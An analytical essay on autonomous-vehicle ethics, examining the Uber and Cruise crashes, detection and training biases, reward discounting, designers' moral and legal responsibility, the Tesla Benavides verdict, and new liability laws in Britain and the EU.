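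In Uber's defence, the company expected the operator to brake before the car hit anyone at full speed, and an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to do so. The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing a planned movement "may be reasonable from a technical perspective" in a system still under development. It objected to combining the suppression with a design that didn't brake when braking could only reduce the harm, because that removed a layer of protection.

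Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements with its system switched on. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. Uber had put its cars on public roads without resolving the conflict between the systems. After the crash, it changed its radar frequency and worked out with Volvo which system should take priority.

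Uber also removed the one-second delay and reported no increase in false alarms. This partly supports the engineers, since the trade-off that seemed to need a moral judgment may have barely existed. But by then Uber was testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, so the result is weak evidence about false alarms at 45 mph. Uber had also accepted the danger to pedestrians before it knew how many more false alarms it would get by removing the delay.

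### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran over a woman in San Francisco and then dragged her. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its conduct and the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes. The legal scholar Smith (2024) noted that Quinn Emanuel's clients include Cruise and General Motors. The safety engineer Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined the timelines from the two firms' reports and drew harsher conclusions than the firms did.

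The woman was crossing against the signal as the Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan pulled away from the lights side by side. During the 2.6 seconds she took to cross the Cruise car's lane, it sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph. A learned model had predicted that she would be out of the way before the car arrived. The prediction was correct, but it didn't determine how much room the car should leave in case it was wrong. Koopman thinks that speeding up may have broken California's traffic code, which requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down or do whatever else is needed to keep the pedestrian safe.

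Oncoming traffic then stopped her in the next lane, where the Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the Cruise car. According to Exponent, the car would have missed her completely if it had begun braking when she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact. It sent the braking command about half a second later. By then the software had largely lost track of her as a pedestrian. It braked because something was in the road and Cruise had designed it to treat an unidentified obstacle as if it might be a vulnerable road user. Uber's software, by contrast, had treated an unknown object as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. Both companies had to decide how a car should respond to an object it couldn't identify, and Cruise made the more cautious choice.

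The car's next action was worse. After running over the woman and stopping, it moved off again about a twentieth of a second later to pull over to the side of the road, dragging her some 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. The software had misclassified the crash as a side impact, as Fortune (2024) also reported, so it carried out a manoeuvre meant to get a damaged car out of traffic. Engineers call the result a "minimal risk condition", but Koopman points out that the term only means a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. It doesn't require anyone to check that the risk is as low as possible, or to consider a person underneath the car.

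The threshold formula applies here too. If dragging somebody is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a lane until a remote employee has looked at the cameras, the car should stay where it is unless the chance that somebody is underneath is below about 0.01 per cent. The car had just hit something, seconds after tracking a pedestrian a few feet away, so no sensible estimate could have been that low. It should have stayed put even if dragging was only 100 times as bad, so getting this right didn't require a controversial moral theory. The engineers are right to call the error a mistake of perception.

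However, software that acts on the most probable label also has a threshold. With two possible labels, the threshold is 50 per cent, which is correct only if both mistakes are equally bad. Whatever calculation led Cruise's software to "side impact", the car then acted as if the label were certain. In its recall of 950 vehicles, the company told NHTSA that the software might make a car pull over "instead of remaining stationary" after a collision. Koopman thinks the car should at least have needed permission from remote staff before moving. That would sometimes leave cars blocking the road, and San Francisco had already complained that Cruise's cars obstructed traffic and emergency crews. Pulling over was a reasonable aim, but Cruise didn't allow enough for the possibility that the software was wrong.

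Exponent found no hardware or software failure. The parts did what their designers had specified, which leaves the specification to explain the result.

### Whom the detectors miss

A single threshold treats everyone alike only if the detector recognises everyone equally well. Suppose it reports half the true probability whenever the pedestrian is a child. A company that sets its threshold for stopping at 0.1 per cent has in effect set it at 0.2 per cent for children, so a missed child counts as much as about 500 needless stops instead of 1,000. This can happen without anyone choosing to value children less, and an engineer in Germany could build such a detector without writing down any of the age-based weights that German law forbids.

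People on both sides often sound too certain about whether real detectors have such a fault. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by co-author Martim Brandao, who found that pedestrian-detection algorithms had unequal miss rates. It also cites research in which recognition models did worse on kinds of objects that were rare in the training data. That is a plausible reason to worry about children and darker-skinned people, who may be scarce in a dataset.

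It doesn't establish how often a working robotaxi misses either group. A robotaxi combines cameras with radar and lidar and records the same person many times, so missing someone in one image needn't lead to a crash. Skin tone should affect lidar much less than cameras, but a child's height could affect both. Robotaxi companies are not known to publish miss rates by age or skin tone, though they could measure them on their own recordings. If a company finds a difference, more training data may reduce it. Until the difference is reduced, the company has to decide whether to lower the detection threshold for everyone and accept more needless stops.

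### What to train a car for

A learned driving system may have no threshold to lower, so its designers influence it earlier, through training. In *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, Basl and Behrends imagine two programmers who disagree about how much of the training data should show unavoidable crashes. The first wants to concentrate on ordinary driving because such crashes are so rare. The second replies that doing the right thing in them is extremely important, however rare they are. The first answers that too much crash data could make the car worse at ordinary driving, or even get it into more crashes. Basl and Behrends call this disagreement ethical because it depends on what the programmers value.

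Suppose a fleet would otherwise kill 100 people a year in ordinary driving and four in unavoidable crashes, and that the second programmer's extra crash data would reduce the four to two. If the extra data also makes ordinary driving 1 per cent more deadly, total deaths fall from 104 to 103, and the second programmer is right. If it makes ordinary driving 5 per cent more deadly, the total rises to 107, and the first programmer is right. As long as both want the fewest deaths, they only need to find out which percentage is correct, so an engineer could fairly call this part of the dispute factual.

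The programmers could still disagree if the two plans harmed different people. The first plan might save more lives overall, but most of the remaining deaths might be among cyclists. The programmers could not determine from test results whether to accept that.

Basl and Behrends also use the example to criticise people who want to copy verdicts from trolley cases into cars. Suppose a trolley case convinces both programmers that they should save as many lives as possible. The best way to do this may be to leave unavoidable crashes out of the training. A car trained like that might, in a very rare emergency, drive into five people instead of one. The programmers would regret this, but they would still have followed the principle, because it applies to everything the car does and not just to the emergency.

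This fits Keeling's distinction between a criterion of rightness, which explains what makes an act right, and a decision procedure, which is a method of deciding what to do. The programmers use the number of lives saved as their criterion, but the car's decision procedure is whatever its network has learned, which may not involve counting people.

Given this distinction, an engineer can't conclude that no moral choice went into a network just because it contains no moral terms. Nor does the soundness of a moral principle show that the car should calculate with it. Even when people agree on a criterion, the trained car may not meet it, and as with EthicAR, only tests can show whether it does.

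### What the car is rewarded for

Some systems, such as EthicAR, learn from rewards instead of examples. Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, expects automated cars to use a model called a partially observed Markov decision process. The car can't see everything, so it keeps a probability for each state the street might be in and updates these as it drives. Its estimate of the total reward it will collect in the long run is called a value function, and in a common form that total is

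r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Engineers normally choose the discount factor, γ, to make training work well, but it can also change how the car behaves around people. Suppose a car chooses an action ten times a second. Slowing down now carries a penalty of 1, while not slowing down brings a 0.5 per cent chance of hitting a pedestrian five seconds later, which carries a penalty of 1,000. Without discounting, the expected penalty for the collision is 5, so the car slows down. With γ at 0.99, the collision counts for 61 per cent of its full penalty, or about 3, and the car still slows down. With γ at 0.95, it counts for less than 8 per cent, or about 0.4, and the car keeps its speed. If nothing else changes, the car then slows down only when the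 collision is about three seconds away, so the pedestrian gets two seconds' less warning even if the engineer never thought about pedestrians when setting γ.

Having a "value function" does not show that a program makes moral judgments, since chess programs have them too. Roff's argument is about who chooses the goals. A car has several, such as saving energy and keeping its passengers comfortable, and when they conflict, an engineer has to rank them or decide how much of one to give up for another. Roff thinks it absurd to give the car a moral duty not to kill, but reasonable to question the engineers who chose its objectives. She is therefore among those who assign the moral reasoning to designers.

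Roff and Keeling agree that mathematics can't supply the right answer to a trolley case, but they disagree about whether to study such cases. Roff writes that "unless one already knows the right answer, the math cannot help", and takes this as a reason to stop discussing trolleys. She argues that a car could learn what to do in a trolley case only after hundreds or thousands of rehearsals, each with a right answer that philosophers haven't agreed on. Keeling takes the same limit as a reason to study trolley cases first. Roff is more persuasive about how a car learns, and Keeling about where the penalties come from, but neither gives an engineer a way to choose between a penalty of 100 and one of 1,000.

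Roff also wants engineers to consider effects beyond driving itself. For instance, retailers might use automated cars to deliver goods to affluent customers nearby, while poor districts without a supermarket get nothing. Such effects matter, but they depend far more on prices and business plans than on the driving software. An engineer could accept that they raise ethical questions and still deny that those questions are part of the task of driving.

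### Habits copied from human drivers

A car trained on recordings of human drivers can copy their unequal treatment of pedestrians, even though this method seems to avoid the problem of choosing rewards. Researchers at UT Austin set up cameras at two intersections and had students code thousands of encounters between cars and pedestrians. Drivers were less likely to yield to people who appeared to be male, homeless, or Black or brown. The researchers also recorded that the same groups were more likely to cross outside the crosswalk or against the signal, which could explain part of the difference. Two intersections are a small sample, but the Portland research that Himmelreich cites points to a similar racial difference.

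A network rewarded for matching these drivers would also be rewarded for matching their habits. It wouldn't need a label for race, because the camera images show skin tone and clothing, and learning any pattern that predicts the driver's next action would improve its score. A company can remove recordings of bad driving or penalise the behaviour afterwards, but it first has to notice the pattern and judge it bad. Even RSS can inherit human habits if engineers estimate its braking limits from recorded traffic.

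Yoldas and colleagues looked for something similar in language models, which some researchers now use to give driving software "common sense". They had a model describe images in which a lone pedestrian near the car was about to cross. After removing any mention of gender and any hint that the car had to stop, they were left with 3,157 descriptions. They then added personal characteristics, such as a religion or a disability, and compared how often four models said the car should stop.

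Three of the models nearly always stopped. The stopping rate of GPT-4o, the largest model, differed by about half a percentage point between religions. Llama-3.1 stopped at least 99.6 per cent of the time for every disability label except "paralysed", where the rate was 95 per cent. Qwen-3 did far worse, stopping for 92 per cent of pedestrians described without a gender, 61 per cent of those described as female, and only 10 per cent of those described as paralysed.

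This shows that a word that should make no difference, or make a driver more careful, can make a model less likely to stop. It is weaker evidence that the models have copied human drivers. The drivers in Austin yielded less to men, whereas Qwen-3 yielded least to women, and a third model, Mistral, yielded slightly more to women than to men. The models learned from text rather than driving, so their faults needn't resemble a driver's. The figure for "paralysed" may have an innocent explanation, since a model could infer that a paralysed person isn't about to walk into the road. That inference would still be dangerous because the person might be in a wheelchair.

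Yoldas and colleagues couldn't find pairs of photographs in which only the pedestrian differed, so they used a different test for models that read images. They asked each model whether the pedestrian meant to cross and whether the car had to stop for that person to cross safely. When a model answered yes to both, they asked whether the car should stop. The typical rate of yes answers to this last question ranged from 30 per cent for the best model to 1 per cent for the worst. The rates also varied with the gender, skin tone, ethnicity and religion that the model itself assigned to the pedestrian. But the low rates seem the more urgent finding, because a model that answers that the car has to stop and then that it shouldn't is unfit to drive, whoever is crossing.

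Apart from GPT-4o, these were small general-purpose models, which the researchers chose partly because large ones are hard to run in a car. None had extra training for the task, and no robotaxi company is known to let such a model decide when to brake. A driving system would also see a person rather than read the word "Muslim". The results are a warning to anyone planning to put a language model in charge of a car, but they are weak evidence about the cars now on the road.

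The test also contains a value judgment, because it counts every difference between groups as a fault. That is right for religion but not obviously right for disability or age. A careful driver gives a blind pedestrian or a small child more room than other people. Removing all such differences would make the car's driving less considerate, so somebody has to decide which characteristics should affect it, and in which direction.

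### Every product has settings

The engineers' best reply largely accepts that these settings contain value judgments, but denies that the machine therefore needs moral reasoning. A smoke alarm has a threshold too. If it is too sensitive, people take out the battery, and if it isn't sensitive enough, they can die in a fire. Its designers weighed those outcomes, just as engineers choose a safety margin for a bridge, but few people would say that a smoke alarm needs ethics. The NTSB says that errors and failures are normal while any product is under development. On this view, the Uber crash calls for better safety engineering, which already has methods for weighing one kind of failure against another.

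Much of this is right. Setting a threshold doesn't require a machine that reasons morally, and even if the choice involves a value judgment, philosophers wouldn't necessarily make it better than experienced safety engineers. Nearly everything that went wrong in Tempe and San Francisco was also wrong by ordinary engineering standards. Engineers don't need to settle a dispute in moral theory to know that a car should brake before hitting someone and check underneath before moving off.

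But anyone who gives this reply has given up the claim that ethics adds nothing to the task. If every product contains judgments about acceptable harm, so does an automated car. Safety engineers make some of those judgments, which are still value judgments even when they are called technical.

Driverless cars also differ in degree from other machines that use thresholds. Volvo's emergency braking has one, but it normally works alongside a human driver, who can brake earlier if the system misses somebody. A driverless car has no such driver, so its safety depends on the threshold in a way the Volvo's doesn't. Removing the human isn't enough to make a setting contentious, since lifts have run without operators for decades and their door sensors have thresholds too. But a lift can be very cautious because reopening the doors takes only a few seconds. A car that was equally cautious about every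 doubtful shape would hardly move, and every setting that lets it move leaves some risk to people who never agreed to ride in it. The NTSB also notes that, unlike most products, these cars are tested on public roads.

The comparison with bridges also supports the engineers' case less than they might expect. Bridge designers work to published codes, so an outsider can look up the safety margins and object to them. Companies rarely publish the confidence threshold at which a car brakes, and with a learned system they may not have a single number to publish.

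## Whether designers are morally responsible for what the machine does

Somebody at the company chose the threshold for braking, or the training that replaced it, but that person didn't steer into the cyclist and may never have heard of the street where the crash happened. Philosophers usually say that moral responsibility for an outcome requires control and knowledge. The person must have been able to change the outcome by acting differently, and must have known what the action might lead to or been at fault for not knowing. A driver who has his first seizure at the wheel lacks control, and a nurse who injects a drug that somebody else mislabelled lacks knowledge. But a driver who never has his brakes checked can't excuse a crash by saying he didn't know they were worn.

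"Responsible" has more than one meaning. A person is answerable for an action if others can fairly ask her to explain it, and blameworthy if they can fairly resent her for it. A surgeon whose patient dies despite a competent operation is answerable but not blameworthy. Legal responsibility means that a court can punish people or make them pay compensation, and it can order compensation without blaming anyone. For example, an employer usually has to pay for damage that an employee causes at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong.

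### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argues that learning machines can cause harm that nobody had enough control over to be responsible for. In his account, responsibility for an ordinary machine depends on its operating manual, which describes what the machine will do. An operator who follows the manual is in control and accepts responsibility for the results. If the product does something else, as when a candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. This division of responsibility doesn't work for a machine that changes its own rules after leaving the factory.

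In one of Matthias's examples, a more advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, learns that galloping saves its battery, gallops through a flat and injures a small child. The parents only switched on a toy, and the manufacturer neither programmed the gallop nor predicted it. Matthias thinks programmers have been losing control in stages. They can find and correct any line of ordinary code, but they can't read what a neural network has learned and have to test it from outside. If the network goes on learning in use, even the tests go out of date, and the machine has to make mistakes to improve. He argues that society must then either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face harms for which it would be unjust to blame anyone. Robert Sparrow later made a similar argument about weapons.

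Matthias's argument applies less well to cars than to the robot dog. He expected useful machines to keep learning while in use, but robotaxis generally don't. Companies train a network, test a fixed version and send that version to the whole fleet. A company can't predict every manoeuvre, but it decides when to put each version on the road and can withdraw it.

### Foreseeing a kind of harm

The most important reply to Matthias is that people can foresee a kind of harm without foreseeing any particular case of it. A drunk driver doesn't know whom he will hit, and nobody thinks this excuses him. For a fleet, the point is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose some fault in the software injures a person once in ten million rides. At Waymo's 500,000 paid rides a week, a fleet makes 26 million rides a year, so the company should expect 2.6 such injuries. The chance of at least one is

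1 − e^(−2.6) ≈ 0.93

The company can be almost certain that this fault will hurt nobody on any single ride, but 93 per cent sure that it will hurt somebody over the year.

Matthias argues in a footnote that statistical knowledge doesn't help to decide who is responsible for an error. If 97 per cent of lifts run within 1 per cent of their best performance, he says, that is no guarantee against errors. He may be right about a particular error, but the designers' own action was to release software with a certain error rate, and they need to know that rate to judge the action.

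Another of Matthias's examples supports the reply. A program checks biopsies for lung cancer where no experienced pathologist is available. Its programmers accepted more false alarms to make missed cancers very unlikely, and Matthias thinks they were right to do so. He concludes that nobody can justly hold them responsible for a false alarm, as long as people know the program's limits. It would be more accurate to say that the programmers don't deserve blame but are still answerable for the trade-off, because they made it and can explain it.

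A second reply is that releasing a machine is itself an act, which the company fully controls. Matthias partly accepts this, allowing that a lift maker might be responsible for selling learning lifts without a proper warning, though he adds that there may have been no safer kind to sell. A robotaxi company usually does have safer options, such as lower speeds, fewer streets or a longer wait. In *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure*, an article critical of Waymo, Hatlestad (2026) reports that the company took its cars off freeways in May 2026 because they kept driving into closed construction zones. Three cars later drove into another closure, and California's regulator called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" when it banned them from freeways. Perhaps nobody could have predicted the first error, but after May Waymo knew about this kind of error, so returning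 to freeways meant accepting a known risk.

Two sorts of harm remain. One is harm of a kind that nobody could have foreseen. This is a smaller category than harm that nobody did foresee, which is the subject of *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems* (Porter, 2021). For example, Uber's software didn't allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk, but Uber knew that people cross there, so it could have foreseen this kind of harm.

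The other is harm caused by a car that its designers built and tested with all reasonable care. Nobody deserves blame for that, but human driving produces blameless accidents too. Matthias himself says that when a remotely controlled Mars vehicle falls into a hole in a sandstorm, society blames nobody and shares the cost. Careful robotaxis could reduce road deaths and still leave more of the bereaved with nobody to blame, because many of the deaths they prevented would have been the fault of drunk or distracted drivers. The legal scholar John Danaher calls the unmet desire to punish someone a "retribution gap". This may be a real loss to grieving families, but it hardly seems a reason to accept more road deaths.

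### Many hands

Responsibility can also seem to disappear when the machine is perfectly predictable, because too many people worked on it. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called this "the problem of many hands" and described it as one of the barriers to accountability in computing. She took the name from the political theorist Dennis Thompson, who had used it for government officials. One of her cases was the Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, some of them fatal. No single decision explains the deaths, because the software had faults, the machine's makers had left out hardware safeguards that earlier models had, and they were slow to believe the hospitals' reports.

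Uber's crash in Tempe was similar.

| Who | What they controlled | What they knew or should have known | Legal outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator in the car | The brake | That she had to watch the road | Guilty plea and probation |
| The engineers | The one-second delay, and the rule against hard braking that could only soften a crash | That a late emergency would leave the braking to the operator | None |
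| Uber's managers | The number of operators in the car, their supervision, and when to test on public roads | That pedestrians crossed outside crosswalks, and that a lone operator's attention may drift | No charges against the company, which settled with the family |

The delay and the braking rule were each defensible, but the combination was dangerous. The NTSB found that Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division and no formal safety plan, so it was nobody's job to examine the combination. The people who ran the unit could have given somebody that job, so its absence doesn't mean that nobody was responsible.

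A group of computing professionals, engineers and ethicists led by the computer scientist Keith Miller wrote "Moral Responsibility for Computing Artifacts: The Rules" to deal with such excuses. In *Self-Driving Cars*, Borenstein, Herkert and Miller (2017) apply its five rules to automated driving. Under the first rule, people who design, develop or deploy a computing artefact are "morally responsible for that artifact, and for the foreseeable effects of that artifact". They share this responsibility with one another and with anyone who knowingly uses the artefact.

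Under the second rule, shared responsibility is "not a zero-sum game". If ten engineers are responsible for a dangerous setting and an eleventh becomes responsible too, the first ten are no less responsible. This is one way moral responsibility differs from fault in court, where a jury may have to divide 100 per cent among the parties, so a larger share for one means a smaller share for another.

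The first rule depends heavily on the word "foreseeable", and Borenstein and colleagues admit that people will dispute what designers of a new technology should foresee. The second rule helps by tying each person's responsibility to what that person could reasonably foresee. Borenstein and colleagues also distinguish designers, who make the higher-level decisions, from coders, who mostly carry them out. One part of Uber's software ruled out hard braking when it could only soften a crash. A coder working on another part could have written the one-second delay exactly as specified without knowing this, but her manager would have had less excuse for not knowing.

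### Months to decide

A programmer may bear more responsibility for an outcome than a driver would for the same outcome, because, as Patrick Lin points out, the programmer has months to think and the driver has an instant. We treat a driver's panicked swerve into a motorcyclist as a reaction, but Lin says it looks more like premeditated homicide if a programmer told the car to make that swerve in the same conditions. The programmer could have asked for advice, run simulations or refused, so she had more knowledge and control than the driver.

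Comparing designers' advance decisions to premeditated murder goes too far. Premeditation makes a murder worse because the murderer had time to give up a wrongful aim and didn't. A design team normally aims to reduce injuries and doesn't know who will suffer the ones that remain. Hospitals write triage rules before a disaster because doctors would make worse choices in a panic. People may die under those rules, but we think better of a hospital for having written them. Germany even requires carmakers to set some priorities in advance for unavoidable crashes.

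A design team has time to deliberate, so it can't cite surprise or panic as an excuse, as a driver might, and it is answerable for its reasons. Whether it deserves more blame than the driver depends on those reasons. Suppose a team works out that its cars would injure fewer people if they drove 30 centimetres further from cyclists, but keeps them close because its customers prefer it. That team deserves more blame than a nervous driver who passes too close. A team that chose the safest position it could find deserves less blame than that driver, even if a car in that position eventually kills someone.

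A company can't escape moral responsibility by avoiding discussion of how its machines should act. If it had months to consider how its cars should pass cyclists and never did, it is at fault for its ignorance, just as a driver can be at fault for not knowing that their brakes are worn.

The argument is weaker for learned driving systems. An engineer who picks a discount factor to make training stable may also shorten the warning pedestrians get, but she hasn't premeditated that effect. At most, she was negligent in not testing for it. But the team had months to choose the training data, the rewards and the tests, so it is answerable for those choices.

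### "Just engineering"

Setting the thresholds at Uber and Cruise involved value judgments, so people who describe all this as "just engineering" are wrong if they mean that nobody made any. They may instead mean that an engineer who met the standards and followed instructions has done her duty.

The best-known test of that claim is the Ford Pinto, a 1970s car whose fuel tank could rupture and catch fire when the car was hit from behind. It met the rear-collision standards of its time, but people still burned to death. The philosopher Richard De George argued in 1981 that engineers must meet current safety standards but don't generally have to challenge their managers' decisions, since doing so could end their careers. He thought regulators were mainly responsible for correcting such problems.

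Borenstein and colleagues disagree. Standards develop more slowly than automated cars do, so an engineer may know of a danger that no standard covers. They want each company to run monitored trials on test tracks before it deploys its cars, to show that the cars won't make the roads less safe, much as drug companies have to test new drugs. They think engineers share the responsibility for such trials, even when managers press them to move faster.

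De George's concern about careers is fair. Few of us would expect a junior engineer to give up her job over a following distance that she thinks is slightly too short. That makes her less blameworthy for keeping quiet, but the manager who overruled her is no less to blame. Engineers also have moral duties as engineers, since their professional codes require them to put the public's safety first.

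The phrase can also increase an engineer's responsibility. If Chatham is right that a choice between two victims usually follows from an earlier mistake, good engineering could have prevented the crash, and the engineers can't say they faced a tragic dilemma.

### The moral crumple zone

In practice, blame often falls on whoever was nearest to the machine. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that a human operator with limited control over an automated system can similarly absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Her cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447, after which many people focused on the mistakes of the operators and pilots.

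The Uber prosecution partly fits her description. In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. In 2020 a grand jury charged the operator with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years' supervised probation. She had real control, since she would have had time to brake if she hadn't been watching a television show. But before the crash Uber had cut the crew from two operators to one, and the NTSB found that the company seldom checked the recordings that would have shown operators using their phones. Uber should have expected operators to stop paying attention, as people tend to do when they watch a machine that rarely fails. The operator deserved some of the blame, but she was the only person charged.

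Taking the operator out of the car doesn't end the problem, because companies still employ remote staff. Centrum.cz's *Samořídící auta porušují zákony a blokují záchranáře* describes a Waymo car in Austin that stopped for a school bus on 12 January 2026, consulted a remote worker, received wrong information and then passed the bus. Waymo could blame the worker, but it says that remote staff only offer context and suggestions, and that the software always does the driving. By its own account, then, Waymo's software passed a stopped school bus relying on one wrong answer. According to Hatlestad, the company had recalled more than 3,000 vehicles the month before for passing school buses.

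### The Benavides verdict

In August 2025 a Florida jury found that the driver was not solely to blame for a fatal crash involving a 2019 Tesla Model S. The car had Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that requires the driver to watch the road, so it wasn't an automated car in the sense used here. The driver, George McGee, dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, which struck two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

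Judge Beth Bloom's pretrial *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (US District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) reviewed the evidence. A great deal of it counted against McGee, who had overridden Autopilot's 45 mph limit for that road by pressing the accelerator. He admitted that it was his job to notice stop signs and that nothing had prevented him from avoiding the crash.

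There was also evidence against Tesla. Tesla wrote in the owner's manual that Autopilot's steering was only for highways and limited-access roads, but it let drivers switch it on anywhere, including the two-lane road where McGee crashed. The car detected the stop sign, the SUV and a pedestrian but didn't sound an alarm. In the three months he had owned the car, McGee had collected 23 "strikeouts" for inattention. He often bypassed them by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and switching Autopilot on again. Tesla recorded this misuse and did little to restrict it. After a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016, the NTSB had recommended limiting such systems to the conditions they were designed for.

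Tesla argued that McGee was the only real cause of the crash. The judge replied that an injury can have several legal causes, and let a jury decide whether Autopilot's design had encouraged McGee to rely on it too much. This is close to the second of The Rules, because McGee's fault didn't cancel Tesla's.

The jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. It ordered Tesla to pay the estate and Angulo $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, about $243 million in total. Compensation depends on the harm to the victims, whereas punitive damages, which made up more than four-fifths of the award, depend on how badly the defendant behaved and are the part of the law most like moral blame. Before the trial, the judge had said that a reasonable jury could find that Tesla acted "in reckless disregard of human life", since it had received a warning and had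 the means to restrict the system.

The percentages are a poor guide to moral responsibility, however. If McGee had been the one injured and had sued Tesla, the same split would have left him with nothing in most US states, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). Tesla was liable for damages in this case because the victims were bystanders, but its conduct would have been the same either way.

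The verdict may still be overturned. In February 2026 Bloom refused to overturn it, rejecting arguments that McGee deserved sole blame and that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers" (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed. Business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce supported the company, warning that the verdict could hold back innovation (Kang, 2026, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers answered that liability encourages companies to make safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). In November Tesla was still asking the appeals court to overturn the verdict (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

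Tesla's main defence is to blame the driver, George McGee, who was found 67 per cent at fault. Whatever the court decides, a robotaxi company won't be able to use that defence, because its cars have no driver.

### Waymo's plan for a fatal crash

At a technology conference in 2025, an interviewer asked Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, whether society would accept a death that a robot might have caused. She said she thought it would. Waymo's staff don't ask whether its cars will be in fatal crashes, she said: "We say 'when.' And we plan for them." Streetsblog USA's *The False ‘Trolley Problem’ At the Heart of the Autonomous Vehicle Debate* reports that the plan seemed to involve temporarily taking cars off the road to retest them.

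By making this remark, Waymo gave up any claim that such a death would be unforeseeable, but it did not admit blame in advance. A hospital that opens a heart-surgery unit knows that some patients will die there, and it would be irresponsible not to plan for it. Unlike those patients, who agree to the operation, pedestrians never agreed to Waymo's presence, so the company owes them more than the assurance that its cars are safer on average. It should be able to show that it took every reasonable precaution for people outside the car.

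Streetsblog USA objects to accepting any deaths, and argues that cities could prevent many of them with protected cycle lanes and other safety measures. This is a fair point, because a city that leaves cyclists in fast traffic shares responsibility for what happens to them. But Waymo is still responsible for how its cars pass them.

A machine can be involved in a death without its designers being responsible for it. In August 2026 a man died in Dallas after a car hit him and he then struck a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). To decide whether Waymo shares any blame, we would need to know whether its car had time to react and whether its designers had prepared it for someone landing in its path, as also happened in the Cruise crash.

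### Who the law makes answerable

Lawmakers can decide who must pay or answer for a crash before anyone has settled who is to blame. San Francisco's police couldn't use their usual procedure for moving violations on a driverless car, because it assumed there was a driver to ticket. The gap came from that assumption rather than from unpredictable software. Centrum.cz reports that since July 2026 officers in California have been able to write a notice of noncompliance instead, which the company must pass to the state regulator within 72 hours, or 24 if the incident put someone in danger of injury. The regulator can use the notice to restrict the fleet, though the notice isn't a fine or an admission of guilt. Texas makes the vehicle's owner or the permit holder responsible for traffic offences.

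Once its authorisation scheme begins, Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 will require each self-driving vehicle to have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually its manufacturer or software developer, which is answerable for how the vehicle drives. While the vehicle is driving itself, prosecutors won't be able to charge the person in the driving seat with offences such as speeding or dangerous driving. This will protect that person from becoming a "moral crumple zone", someone blamed for a machine's failure despite having little control over it.

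If the company's car drives badly, the regulator can fine the company or suspend its authorisation, but the company isn't prosecuted for the driving as a human driver would be. It does commit a crime if it withholds safety information or gives false information about safety, and the penalties are heavier if someone then dies or is seriously injured. Under a separate law from 2018, the car's insurer compensates the victim first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. An injured pedestrian therefore doesn't have to work out which of many engineers made the mistake.

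The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes the manufacturer pay for injuries caused by a defect, even if nobody was careless. Claimants still have to prove the defect and its link to the injury, but a court can presume either one if the technology makes proof excessively difficult. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after sale when they judge whether it is defective. A manufacturer that still controls the software through updates can't escape liability by saying the defect appeared after sale.

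The directive closes part of Matthias's gap, but only for compensation. The parents of the injured child could claim against the maker of the robot dog without showing that anyone should have predicted the gallop. But the directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, so it wouldn't help the executive in another of Matthias's examples, who misses a business meeting because a learning lift leaves him waiting for half an hour. A manufacturer can also avoid paying if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. EU countries may restrict this defence, but where it applies, the injured person bears the cost.

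## Whether the same reasoning holds for weapons

Every harm considered so far has been a side effect. No car company wants to hit cyclists, so the company, its passengers and the cyclists disagree only about how much to give up to prevent collisions. An army, however, uses weapons to kill, and the law of war lets it kill enemy soldiers. Better sensing makes a car safer for everyone near it, but it helps a weapon hit whatever its users choose. For example, a camera that helps a drone avoid hitting a farmer could also help it find a dissident.

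Soldiers also try to avoid detection by wearing camouflage and jamming sensors, whereas cyclists wear lights so that drivers will see them. The weapon's task is easier in one respect, because it can usually hold its fire in uncertain cases, while a car doing 50 km/h can't just do nothing. But if the weapon holds its fire, the soldiers it was sent to protect may die.

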